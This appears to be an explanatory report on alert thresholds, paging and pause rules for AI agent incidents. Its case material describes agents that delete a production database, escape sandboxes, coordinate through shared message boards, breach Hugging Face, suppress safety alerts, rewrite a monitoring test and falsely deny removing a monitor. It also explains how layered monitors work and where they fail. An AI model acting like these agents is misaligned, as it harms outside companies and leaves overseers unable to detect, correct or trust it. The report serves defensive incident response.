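As before, p is the probability that the alert is real and C is the loss from the interruption. This table uses invented values to show how the threshold changes.

| What the agent did | Harm prevented by responding tonight, as a multiple of C | Page if the probability exceeds |
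|---|---|---|
| Overwrote a scratch file in its own workspace | 0 | Never |
| Used a credential it found, which can only read test data | 2 | 50% |
| Used a credential it found, which can change production systems, and is still running | 50 | 2% |
| Posted confidential code on a public site, where it is still online | 1,000 | 0.1% |

With the first monitor alone, an alert has a 0.45% chance of being real, which justifies a page only for the leaked code. After the assumed second check, the chance is 29%, which also justifies a page for the credential with production access. The second check is worth using until the preventable harm of an event reaches about 2,200 times C. Above that, skipping the check would detect an extra 9% of events, which would outweigh the 198 additional false pages a day. But nobody can answer 200 pages a day properly, so a team with risks that large needs a better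 monitor or tighter permissions.

The severity of a command can depend on the agent's permissions. In the PocketOS case, the token gave access to everything in the customer's Railway account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to one project. With a token for a test project, the same deletion would have destroyed only test data. An alert should include what the agent's credentials allow, which a script can look up without using a model.

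Whether an action can be undone affects both the size of the harm and the time available to respond, so the urgency of an alert should depend on when the chance to undo the action ends. On May 1, after the deletion, Railway (2026) announced that it had changed its API so that customers can undo a deletion for 48 hours, as its dashboard already allowed. A ticket is then enough on a Tuesday if the deletion hasn't taken a service offline. But if an agent deletes a database at five on a Friday afternoon, a ticket that waits until nine on Monday morning is 16 hours too late.

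Legal deadlines can have the same effect. Carlucci and colleagues note that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires companies to report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. A ticket left over the weekend could use up the whole 24 hours.

An alert is of limited use after a fast, permanent action, so the software has to check beforehand. Auto mode therefore skips the classifier check for tools that only read files and for edits inside the project, which the user can review and reverse through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier. By August Anthropic had added "hard denies" for actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service.

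Blocking also makes false alarms less disruptive, because the agent usually just tries another method. In a run with 100 checked actions, a 0.4% false-alarm rate gives a 33% chance of at least one wrong block, if the errors are independent. That would be intolerable if each block paged someone.

Anthropic's August analysis combined severity, reach and reversibility in one scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and permanent harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code, scored 10. Anthropic used the scale for research, but it would suit on-call work better than a scale based on the model's motives, because an engineer who has to restore a database needs the alert equally quickly whether the deletion was accidental or deliberate. OpenAI's highest level is meant for behaviour such as scheming, and an accidental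 deletion might rank below it.

### When to tell the police

When someone misuses an AI system, the company may also have to decide whether to alert people outside it. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a user who had described scenes of gun violence. According to The Decoder, about a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police. Management decided against it, but OpenAI banned the account. According to police, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that about 25 others were injured.

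OpenAI's threshold for a referral was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. In *OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon*, O'Leary (2026) confirmed for the company that human reviewers had considered a referral but not found credible and imminent planning. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence might not discuss the target, means and timing in a conversation. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account.

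Requiring all three details would exclude most real cases. If each appeared independently in half of the conversations that preceded an attack, only one in eight of those conversations would contain all three. Under a looser rule, OpenAI will also report more people to the police who were never going to hurt anyone, and most of the violent text that ChatGPT produces is presumably fiction or idle talk. OpenAI now consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. It also promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police and to review its automated detection thresholds periodically.

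The old threshold called for contacting the police only if a threat was imminent. An on-call team would use imminence only to decide how fast to act, and would still open a ticket for a credible threat without a date. A referral policy could work the same way, with an emergency call for an imminent threat and a slower referral for a credible one with no known date.

The ban did not end the user's access. After the police released the suspect's name, OpenAI found a second account that its system for detecting repeat offenders had missed. The Logic reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the promised changes "cold comfort". In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Nobody can know whether a referral eight months earlier would have prevented the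 shooting. But the automated system had flagged the first account and staff had read the alert, so better detection of that account would not have changed the outcome.

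## How alerts were handled before the Hugging Face intrusion, May to August 2026

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had deliberately turned off some of the safeguards that its customers' agents have. The case is still relevant to on-call practice because OpenAI's staff had received an alert about these agents two weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, is also a rare public account of what on-call staff decided after such an alert.

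The ExploitGym evaluation measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. Agents could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted, and many shared one credential for it. In training runs and later in evaluations, agents found that they could leave each other messages in Artifactory and make it fetch material from the internet.

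| Date | Signal | What OpenAI's staff did | Response the facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents' messages and forbidden internet access | No response described | Page if the runs were still active |
| June 27 | Port-sweep alert | Investigated and let the run continue | Page and pause the run |
| July 5 | Alert after an Artifactory outage | Took Artifactory offline, rebuilt it and resumed evaluations on July 7 | Page, with conditions for restarting |
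| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | Asked the next day whether OpenAI's data was affected | Ticket to check OpenAI's own agents |
| July 19 | Alert on unusual identity-related activity | Began stopping the runs five and a half hours later | Page and pause the runs |

The last column applies the cost-of-waiting rule. OpenAI's report gives no severity levels for these signals.

### What one team saw in May

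On May 12 an agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this the next day and began adding their own. By May 26 agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. OpenAI says that around the same time an internal team saw an agent using the notes as a message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access.

One team at OpenAI knew about the internet access in late May. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, by Metz and Stone, states less exactly that OpenAI knew. OpenAI's report doesn't identify the team or say whom it told, and the leaders who handled the July 5 incident were unaware of the message board.

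The two observations called for different responses. The notes did no damage, and agents wrote them with a credential OpenAI had provided, so a ticket with a named owner would have been enough. Internet access was more urgent because an agent that can reach outside systems can harm other people within minutes. On May 26, agents in an unrelated workload used Hugging Face credentials they had found exposed on the web to create a repository there and set up a relay for their internet requests. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion, but it shows what agents could do once they were online.

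### The June 27 alert

On June 27, a cybersecurity tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program probes many network ports to see which services respond. The sweep by itself was weak evidence of a problem, since agents in a hacking evaluation are told to look for weaknesses. Responders found stronger evidence when they traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a "network pivot", a machine through which they could reach other machines. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

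Responders had apparently missed a more serious incident the evening before, when agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to gain administrator rights and created two administrator accounts. OpenAI describes responders finding evidence of this only on July 5. A runbook for misuse of a shared service could have included a step to list the service's newest administrator accounts.

OpenAI has not explained the on-call staff's reasoning. They may have considered scanning and pivoting normal for a hacking test, and they knew of no damage outside the company. But after their investigation the alert was no longer a doubtful one, and the remaining question was whether to let the agents continue while people learned more. A team should pause a run if

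q × H > D

where q is the probability that continuing leads to serious harm, H is the cost of that harm, and D is the cost of the pause. Suppose a pause costs $50,000 in delays and idle computers, and a break-in at another company would cost $10 million. Pausing is then worthwhile if q is above 0.5%. With agents already using one system to reach others, it would have been hard to argue that the risk was lower than that.

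A team had already seen agents online in late May, which would have made the risk clearer to the June responders. Artifactory had internet access, so agents using it as a pivot might be able to leave OpenAI's network. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the responders knew about the May observation. They discovered the message board themselves, but the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of it eight days later.

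### A stronger response to an outage

Late on July 4, the volume of agent activity made Artifactory unavailable. According to the main text of OpenAI's report, a monitoring alert on July 5 prompted an investigation, but according to its timeline, responders noticed unusual activity as they restored the service. Responders found an unauthorized user account, unauthorized repositories and plugins that could run commands. They took Artifactory offline that day, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running about five and a half hours after the timeline's entry for the security incident.

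The evidence on July 5 was stronger than on June 27, which justifies part of the difference. However, the administrator accounts had existed since June 26, and people found them only because of an outage. People have to respond to an outage because the service is unusable until someone repairs it, and the repair requires examining the server. After a port sweep, everyone can keep working. If the agents had sent fewer requests, Artifactory might have stayed up and the compromise might have gone unnoticed for longer.

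OpenAI dealt with the known weaknesses by removing the shared credential from new workloads, blocking the vulnerable paths and restricting the requests agents could make. Rebuilding Artifactory also erased the message board as a side effect. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. By 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents had reached the internet again, and by 16:01 they had a new message board, this time with messages written into directory names.

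The agents still had the same reason to look for a way out. OpenAI later found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the new board. The leaders who handled the incident didn't know about the first board, so they had no reason to require monitoring for another before the evaluations resumed.

### From the restart to July 20

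OpenAI's account includes no alert between the agents' return to the internet on July 8 and the alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19. At least one event in that period could have triggered an alert. On July 9 OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found another way through Artifactory. A blocked connection is often harmless, but this one came from an evaluation whose agents had already compromised Artifactory.

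Agents first obtained secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on July 11 and ran their own commands there at 16:07. By July 13 they had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 and attributed it to "an autonomous AI agent system", according to *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, a Reuters report reprinted by Republic World. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer concerned about its own data. It could also have checked whether its own hacking agents had been in contact with Hugging Face.

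The July 19 alert concerned unusual identity-related calls tied to Artifactory roles inside OpenAI, and nobody yet connected it to Hugging Face. At 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. A team should keep its alerting system's credentials where the agents it monitors can't reach them, even if those agents gain control of the research environment.

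Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, explains that the connection to the Hugging Face intrusion emerged on July 20, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the intrusion. Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on July 21.

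OpenAI had begun stopping the runs before anyone made this connection. By then the agents had gone further than they had on June 27, but responders did not need evidence of harm to another company before acting.

### Missing monitoring, wrong severity or unclear authority

There were no alerts for a long stretch of July because OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which covered most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs, did not cover these evaluations. OpenAI claims in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published with the technical report, that the monitoring it had deployed by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

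That claim may be too favourable. OpenAI used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors' recall for this kind of behaviour, so a test on the same incident would overstate how well they detect new cases. The next section covers a later replay of the incident through newer monitors. A page also helps only if someone acts on it. The June 27 alert reached on-call staff two weeks before the breach, and they let the run continue.

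The best explanation for that decision is that the on-call staff misjudged how serious the activity was. OpenAI concedes that agent behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents. From a security standpoint, the scanning had an innocent explanation, since it happened during a hacking test and no outside attacker was involved. But it was a serious sign of misalignment, because agents that were supposed to work separately were cooperating and using a shared service to go beyond their sandboxes. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviours require escalation, which suggests that the on-call staff lacked an adequate definition.

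The evidence that authority was unclear is more mixed. OpenAI wants clearer rules on who can stop a run, and its statement that on-call staff "advised" against stopping doesn't make clear who made the final decision. But OpenAI doesn't describe anyone who wanted to stop the run and lacked permission. Responders took Artifactory offline on July 5 and stopped evaluations on July 19, so someone had the authority to act on both days. Authority may have mattered more for the restart on July 7. Whoever approved it needed to know both what the agents had been doing and which flaws the security team had fixed.

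Pressure to keep testing could also have affected these decisions. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprinted New York Times story, reports that two employees had warned executives months earlier about poor monitoring of models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. If on-call staff believed a delay would be very damaging, they would have needed stronger evidence before recommending a pause. But the story doesn't connect the executives' reply to the June 27 decision.

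### Criticism and OpenAI's replies

After the July 5 discovery, the security team knew that agents were exploiting Artifactory. Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), called the failure to add monitoring for further attacks then "nothing short of negligence". Jessica Hebenstreit, also quoted by IANS, welcomed the report's publication but thought its details made OpenAI look worse.

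Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had failed to act on several warnings. It also reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. Investigators may later read the reasons on-call staff at other companies give for letting a run continue.

OpenAI defends itself mainly by appealing to hindsight. In its technical report, it concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post from the same day uses "should have". In the post, OpenAI also acknowledges that weaknesses in escalating early warnings contributed to the incident. The hindsight defence is reasonable for the May notes, because nobody could have predicted then what they would lead to. It is weaker for June 27, because responders had already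 identified both the message board and the pivot.

OpenAI also argues that its production safeguards would have flagged the behaviour. It reran parts of the incident through auto-review, a Codex feature in which a second model checks risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments, the second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. In a separate test, running agents with the standard ChatGPT software and system prompt could make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

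These results are evidence about OpenAI's products, but they don't solve the alerting problem. A hacking evaluation has to run without safeguards that block hacking, because they would prevent it from measuring what the model can do. OpenAI's customer safeguards would have flagged the agents' ordinary ExploitGym answers as unsafe too, so an alert based on them would fire throughout a normal test. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for auto-review on these evaluations. The evaluation needed a monitor that could distinguish attacks on the assigned target from attacks on anything else, and send alerts without blocking the assigned work.

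One of Reuters' sources made the more serious allegation that someone or something had disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests of the models. Reuters could not establish whether this was linked to the July intrusion. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when asked to describe them. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the New York Times that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but that it recognized "a need to move faster".

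No independent review has settled these disputes. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the request covered only July 7 to 13, and Greenblatt (2026) confirms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI chose those dates. They exclude the May observation, the June 27 decision, the July 5 response and the July 19 alert, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of all four.

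### The August commitments

OpenAI's plan of action includes changes to what it monitors and to what people must do after an alert. Some of these changes were in place by August, while others were still in development.

| Commitment | Status on August 26 |
|---|---|
| Monitor reasoning and actions wherever a model has tools | Expanding, and required for training and evaluations with the most capable models |
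| Notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces | Goal |
| Page staff at any hour for the most severe alerts | In place |
| Pause the activity unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Expected of responders |
| End an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page | In development |
| Halt evaluations by workload, agent or task type | In development |
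| Define severity levels and the response to each | In development |
| Specify who may pause activity and who may approve its return | Planned |

OpenAI is also setting a minimum standard for monitoring across all its research systems, including monitoring of network traffic and changes to access rights. It is adding sensors on individual machines, automated probes that test its controls, and deceptive tripwires, which could include a fake credential that no assigned task requires. An alert that someone has used the credential should rarely be a false alarm, even in a hacking evaluation, where other suspicious activity, such as a port sweep, may be part of the task.

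On June 27 the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new 30-minute rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false to keep the run going, and their investigation had found that it was real. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts. OpenAI's example is a violation of a critical security boundary, and someone could still decide that a port sweep inside the research network doesn't qualify. Whether the rule would apply to a similar case therefore depends on the severity levels, which are unfinished.

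The rule could have made a large difference on July 19. If the 12:03 alert had paged someone at once, the runs would have had to stop by 12:33. With a 30-minute delay before the page, the deadline would have been 13:03, still 100 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets. This comparison assumes that OpenAI would apply the notification goal for chain-of-thought monitors to this alert, which came from a cybersecurity tool. Responders would also have needed to revoke the agents' credentials.

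A one-hour response would probably have been fast enough at Hugging Face too, where the agents took about eleven and a half hours to go from first stealing secrets to running their own commands. It would be far too slow to stop a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

IANS recommends defining in advance when unexpected agent behaviour becomes an incident, with thresholds for scanning, unauthorized access, credential use and attempts to bypass controls. If an agent crossed one, staff would isolate it and investigate before restoring its access. IANS also recommends comparing activity across agent runs, since signs that look minor in one run can be serious together. For OpenAI, that would have meant connecting what its staff learned in May, June and July, as well as comparing what its agents did.

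False alarms will disrupt more work under the new rule. If two severe alerts fired a day and staff couldn't clear half of them within 30 minutes, they would have to pause some activity every day, and researchers would press them to dismiss alerts sooner. OpenAI has not published how many severe alerts it expects or how many it thinks will be false.

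## Automated investigation before a page, since September 2026

In September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training used DNS, the system that looks up website addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Unlike the July evaluations, this run had monitors, and they flagged the escape within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error stage of training, for its most advanced models. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1.

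These figures come from OpenAI itself and cover one escape that its monitors caught. They show that an alert could reach a person quickly, apparently even on a weekend, but they don't show how many escapes the monitors miss.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system that runs up to four automated checks on an agent's action before it reaches a person. OpenAI uses the system mainly on its own research and its employees' agents, and uses a reduced version for some customers.

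### The four layers

The first layer needs little enough computation to run on a lot of traffic, and the later ones use more computation on fewer cases. These details come from Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

| Layer | What it reads | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | The model's internal activity | Flagged traffic and a random 5% of the rest go to layer 1 |
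| 1: reviewer model | Recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use | Suspicious cases go to layer 2 |
| 2: investigative agent | The agent's full history and the purpose of the task, plus the results of code the investigator runs | A security investigator looks for cases that need intervention, and an alignment investigator for behaviour worth studying |
| 3: automated investigation, for sensitive work | The transcript alongside network logs and other system records | The system decides whether to alert a person |

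Layer 0 doesn't depend on what the agent writes. As a model works, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent what it is processing, and a probe is a small classifier that looks for patterns in them. Earlier research by Anthropic shows how simple a probe can be. Researchers gave a test model a short exchange asking whether it was doing something dangerous, once ending in yes and once in no, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference d can then score any new activations x:

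score = d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ + … + dₙxₙ

A high score means that the new activations resemble the "yes" case more than the "no" case. The test model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and normal code when it gave 2023, and the probe separated the two almost perfectly. It did not separate the two years on questions unrelated to code, so it was not simply detecting the date. However, the researchers were looking for a behaviour they knew was there. OpenAI is still evaluating whether its own probes can detect unknown kinds of misalignment. It sets them to catch as many cases as possible, accepting more false alarms as a result.

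Traffic from reinforcement learning runs for frontier models and from employees' use of Codex skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes. Reviewing all this traffic takes more computation, but problems the probes would have missed still reach the reviewer.

For the same traffic, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to make room in its context window (the text it can take in at once). OpenAI's March monitor ran later, after the whole interaction had ended. A long turn can still delay a check, and OpenAI is moving to checks at least every 30 minutes.

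The layer 2 investigator can find out what the agent was supposed to be doing, so in a hacking evaluation it should raise fewer false alarms than a reviewer that sees only recent commands. Layer 3 adds evidence that the agent did not write. If an agent claims that a connection failed, the network log can show whether it did.

Each check can also discard a real event, as in the earlier two-stage examples. If each of four checks passed 95% of the real events that reached it, 81% of real events would pass all four.

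### What the random 5% can measure

The random sample gives OpenAI a way to estimate what the probes miss. If the reviewer and investigator confirm m serious events in a 5% sample of unflagged traffic, then

estimated misses = m / 0.05 = 20 × m

Suppose that in one month a company confirms 90 events in flagged traffic and two in the random sample. The probes missed an estimated 40 events, so their estimated recall is 90 / (90 + 40), or 69%. But with only two events in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the number of misses runs from about 5 to 145, so recall could be from 38% to 95%. Even if the sample contained no events, the probes could have missed up to 60.

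The sample is much less useful for very rare events. In the earlier example of 200,000 runs a day with one serious event, if the probes have 90% recall, the sample would include an event they missed only about once every 200 days. The sample also adds a lot of work for the reviewer. If the probes flag 2% of runs, the reviewer receives 4,000 flagged runs a day and another 9,800 from the sample.

The estimate counts only events that the later layers recognize, so it misses an event if the agent's reasoning also looks innocent to the reviewer. OpenAI therefore also tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model detected significantly more than those built on two related models, but OpenAI had tuned the monitoring instructions for Sol. Diario TI notes that OpenAI gave no detection rates.

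OpenAI could better estimate the probes' recall using the traffic that skips them. The reviewer already reads all of that traffic, so OpenAI could run the probes on it without acting on their results and count the reviewer's findings that the probes miss.

### From a flag to a page

The security investigator looks for events such as an agent escaping its sandbox or accessing a system without authorization. P0 alerts, the most severe, usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), P0 is the only level that pages the security team immediately.

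False alarms prevent OpenAI from paging around the clock for everything it monitors. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. Other alerts go out during working hours, and OpenAI has switched off notifications for internal Codex traffic. In its August plan, OpenAI listed paging at any hour for the most severe alerts as already in place, so it has either narrowed that commitment or added a workload restriction that it didn't mention in the plan.

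The restriction could have mattered in July because the agents were in an evaluation, not a training run. They first took secrets from Hugging Face at 9:38 on a Friday evening in California, so an alert sent then and held for working hours would have waited until Monday.

### Replaying the July incident

OpenAI also replayed the agents' recorded behaviour to test whether its new monitors would have raised an alert earlier. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face in the real incident. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to stop the agents.

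It isn't clear which escape the replay measured from. According to OpenAI's August timeline, agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on July 8. An alert half an hour later would have come about 76 hours before they took the first secrets. That is more than 30 hours, but the replay may have started from a later escape.

It was Thursday afternoon in California thirty hours before the theft, so someone would probably have been at work. If the same thirty-hour warning had come on a Saturday morning, an alert held until working hours would have arrived after the theft.

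The replay was an easier test than a new incident would be. OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved the monitors, as with its similar claim in August, and recorded agents can't change their tactics in response to new controls. The replay also tested only the alert, not whether staff would act on it, which they failed to do on June 27. Diario TI points out that nobody outside OpenAI has published a validation of the replay, and outside evaluators found gaps in an earlier version of the monitoring system. The DNS case is better evidence because the model was live and a person responded, but it is only one case.

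### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On October 20, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents weakened safety monitoring during ordinary coding work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* dates the cases to October 3 and 6, and Help Net Security gives a detailed account of both.

In the first case, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build evaluation tasks from employee feedback in Slack and told it not to post anything there while searching. When a safety monitor in the pipeline stalled, the agent at first concluded that the instruction did not cover automatic safety alerts. A subagent, a second agent working for the first, agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then changed its mind and ordered the alerts suppressed. The subagent emptied their recipient lists and made suppression a condition for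 saving any result. The monitor kept recording its findings but no longer alerted anyone. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

In the second case, a user asked a GPT-6 Astra agent to copy a serving path, the code that delivers a model's output, from an existing example. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When Astra passed the job to a subagent, it weakened this instruction to keeping the monitoring "as appropriate" to the example, and both agents took that as permission to remove it. They also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required there to be none. Astra didn't mention the monitor when it reported that the work was finished. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said no.

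OpenAI did not rate either case P0, and nothing stopped the runs automatically. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, notes that OpenAI listed no outside parties as affected. Because disabling a monitor makes later damage harder to detect, the rating should depend on what the monitor was protecting, even if the damage done so far would justify a lower one. A ticket may be enough if the monitor covered a small batch of test questions, but a disabled monitor on agents that can change production systems justifies a page.

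OpenAI has also seen several agents launch new deployments with monitoring turned off. OpenAI still monitored the agents, but not those deployments.

OpenAI says it does not "yet have a satisfying explanation" for the behaviour. The agents may not understand why monitoring matters, or they may tend to avoid it and look for a justification. OpenAI plans to examine the models' activations, rerun agents from the same point and build paired evaluations. A paired evaluation could give agents the same ambiguous instruction in two settings, one where following it would silence a safety monitor and one where it would silence an ordinary status message. Silencing the safety monitor more often would suggest that the agents were avoiding oversight, while equal rates would make a general misunderstanding of instructions more likely.

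### When a monitor goes silent

A team can't wait for that explanation before deciding what to do about a monitor that sends no alerts. The monitor may be silent because nothing is wrong, or because an agent or a software fault has disabled it.

A heartbeat is a signal that a monitor sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. A separate service raises an alert when the signal stops. If a monitor sends a heartbeat every minute and the network loses 1% of them at random, alerting after one missing heartbeat would produce about 14 false alarms a day. Waiting for three in a row reduces this to about one every two years and adds only two minutes to the detection delay.

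A simple heartbeat would have missed the October 3 case, because the monitor was still running after the subagent emptied the recipient lists. A team can catch this kind of failure by regularly inserting a harmless test event that should raise an alert, then checking that the alert reaches its destination. Counting real findings is a weaker alternative. A monitor that averages 20 findings a day will almost never have a day with none, but one that averages two will have an empty day about 13% of the time.

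New deployments without monitoring need a separate check because they never sent a heartbeat that could stop. The team can compare all the jobs using a model with all the jobs sending data to a monitor and raise an alert for any that appear only on the first list. That list has to come from the servers that run the model, because an agent could leave its job out of its own configuration files.

Agents also shouldn't be able to change the alert settings. Both October agents could change files that controlled monitoring, including the test meant to protect it. It is safer to keep recipient lists and monitoring tests in a service that agents can't write to, so that changes require approval from someone responsible for monitoring. For agents that run continuously, OpenAI describes combining sandboxes with trusted control-plane services, which manage settings and permissions for other systems.

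OpenAI has also updated auto-review to block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring. This helps when an agent has a legitimate reason to edit nearby code, but the reviewing model can make mistakes. A file permission avoids that risk because it does not depend on how a model interprets "as appropriate".

Logs need similar protection. On October 6, the user got a false answer to the right question. A code-change log that the agent couldn't edit would have shown that the answer was false, and automatically comparing that log with the list of required monitors could have raised an alert before anyone asked.

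### Making silence stop the agent

In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* announced a central service that tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure and can stop them. An agent gets no output from its model without permission from Control Room, which reverses the usual logic of a heartbeat.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how a monitor stops a research job at OpenAI. Control Room gives each job an ID, which the job sends with every request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a monitor sends the job's ID to Control Room, and the engine then refuses further requests from that job. The check is part of the engine because researchers change their own code too often for OpenAI to rely on it for critical protections.

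If Control Room fails, the engine refuses all requests until it recovers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the same happens if someone turns Control Room off or tampers with it. An agent that disabled Control Room would therefore cut off its own model output. This protection covers all research with frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to other research.

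The drawback is that an outage in one service stops all the research that depends on it, so Control Room needs its own burn-rate alerts and on-call rotation.

OpenAI requires research jobs that run agents to have an approved safety case, a documented argument that their protections are adequate. It also plans to require a monitoring safety case for every category of workload and to terminate workloads that fall short. But approval doesn't prove that a job's monitor is working. Under a stronger rule, a job would receive model output only if its monitor had recently passed an end-to-end test. That would have caught the emptied recipient lists, but it would also stop work whenever the test itself broke.

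### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published

OpenAI has published more about response times than detection rates. Most of Anthropic's published evidence is about detection, including the rates in its April account of its internal monitors. Anthropic does not appear to have published how quickly a researcher reads the weekly summaries or which findings can page someone at night.

A weekly batch suits research into rare behaviour but would be too slow to catch an agent that is still using a stolen credential. Anthropic may have faster alerts that it has not described. For its customers, auto mode reduces the need for a fast human response by checking risky commands before they run.

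Google's identity and logging requirements for agents in its production systems should help investigators after an alert. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published paging rules, alert volumes or response times for the agents it uses internally. It may still monitor them, but outsiders cannot compare its response time with OpenAI's 18 minutes in the DNS case. Even if both companies published all their response times, the figures would be hard to compare without knowing how many real events each company's monitors miss.

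### When software should pause first

People have often decided whether to pause an AI system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts that in July the company found a model built for long tasks behaving in ways its earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI suspended internal access and added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited use. A monitor in Control Room can now stop a job without waiting for a person. 凤凰网 reports that the monitor either raises an alert or pauses the task, depending on the risk.

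Software should pause an agent first if the harm it expects to prevent exceeds the expected cost of stopping legitimate work:

p × h × T > (1 − p) × (c × T + R)

Here p is the probability that the alert is real, T is the number of hours until a person decides, and h is the harm per hour if a misbehaving agent continues. Stopping legitimate work costs c per hour, and restarting it costs R. The table uses invented values to compare one coding agent with a large training run. For the coding agent, h is $10,000, c is $100 and R is $20. For the training run, h is $1 million, c is $50,000 and R is $100,000.

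| Workload | Pause first if p exceeds, with a person deciding in 30 minutes | Pause first if p exceeds, with a person deciding in 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One coding agent | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Large training run | 20% | 5.3% |

In the earlier example using auto mode's error rates, an alert had a 7.8% chance of being real after a second check. That is high enough to justify pausing the coding agent, both overnight and when someone can decide within half an hour. It justifies pausing the training run only overnight. A team without night staff should therefore let software pause jobs more readily than a team with someone awake.

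Pausing one agent can also be less disruptive than waking an engineer. The software could suspend an agent when the reviewer flags it and resume it if the investigator clears the case, without involving a person. A false alarm would then waste a few minutes of computer time. Stopping a whole training run is harder to justify because a single suspicious agent can hold up many others.

The formula assumes that harm grows steadily, so it doesn't apply when one command can do all the damage at once. Control Room can take up to 35 seconds to stop a model's output because the inference engines briefly cache permissions, while an agent like the one at PocketOS would have finished deleting the database in nine seconds.

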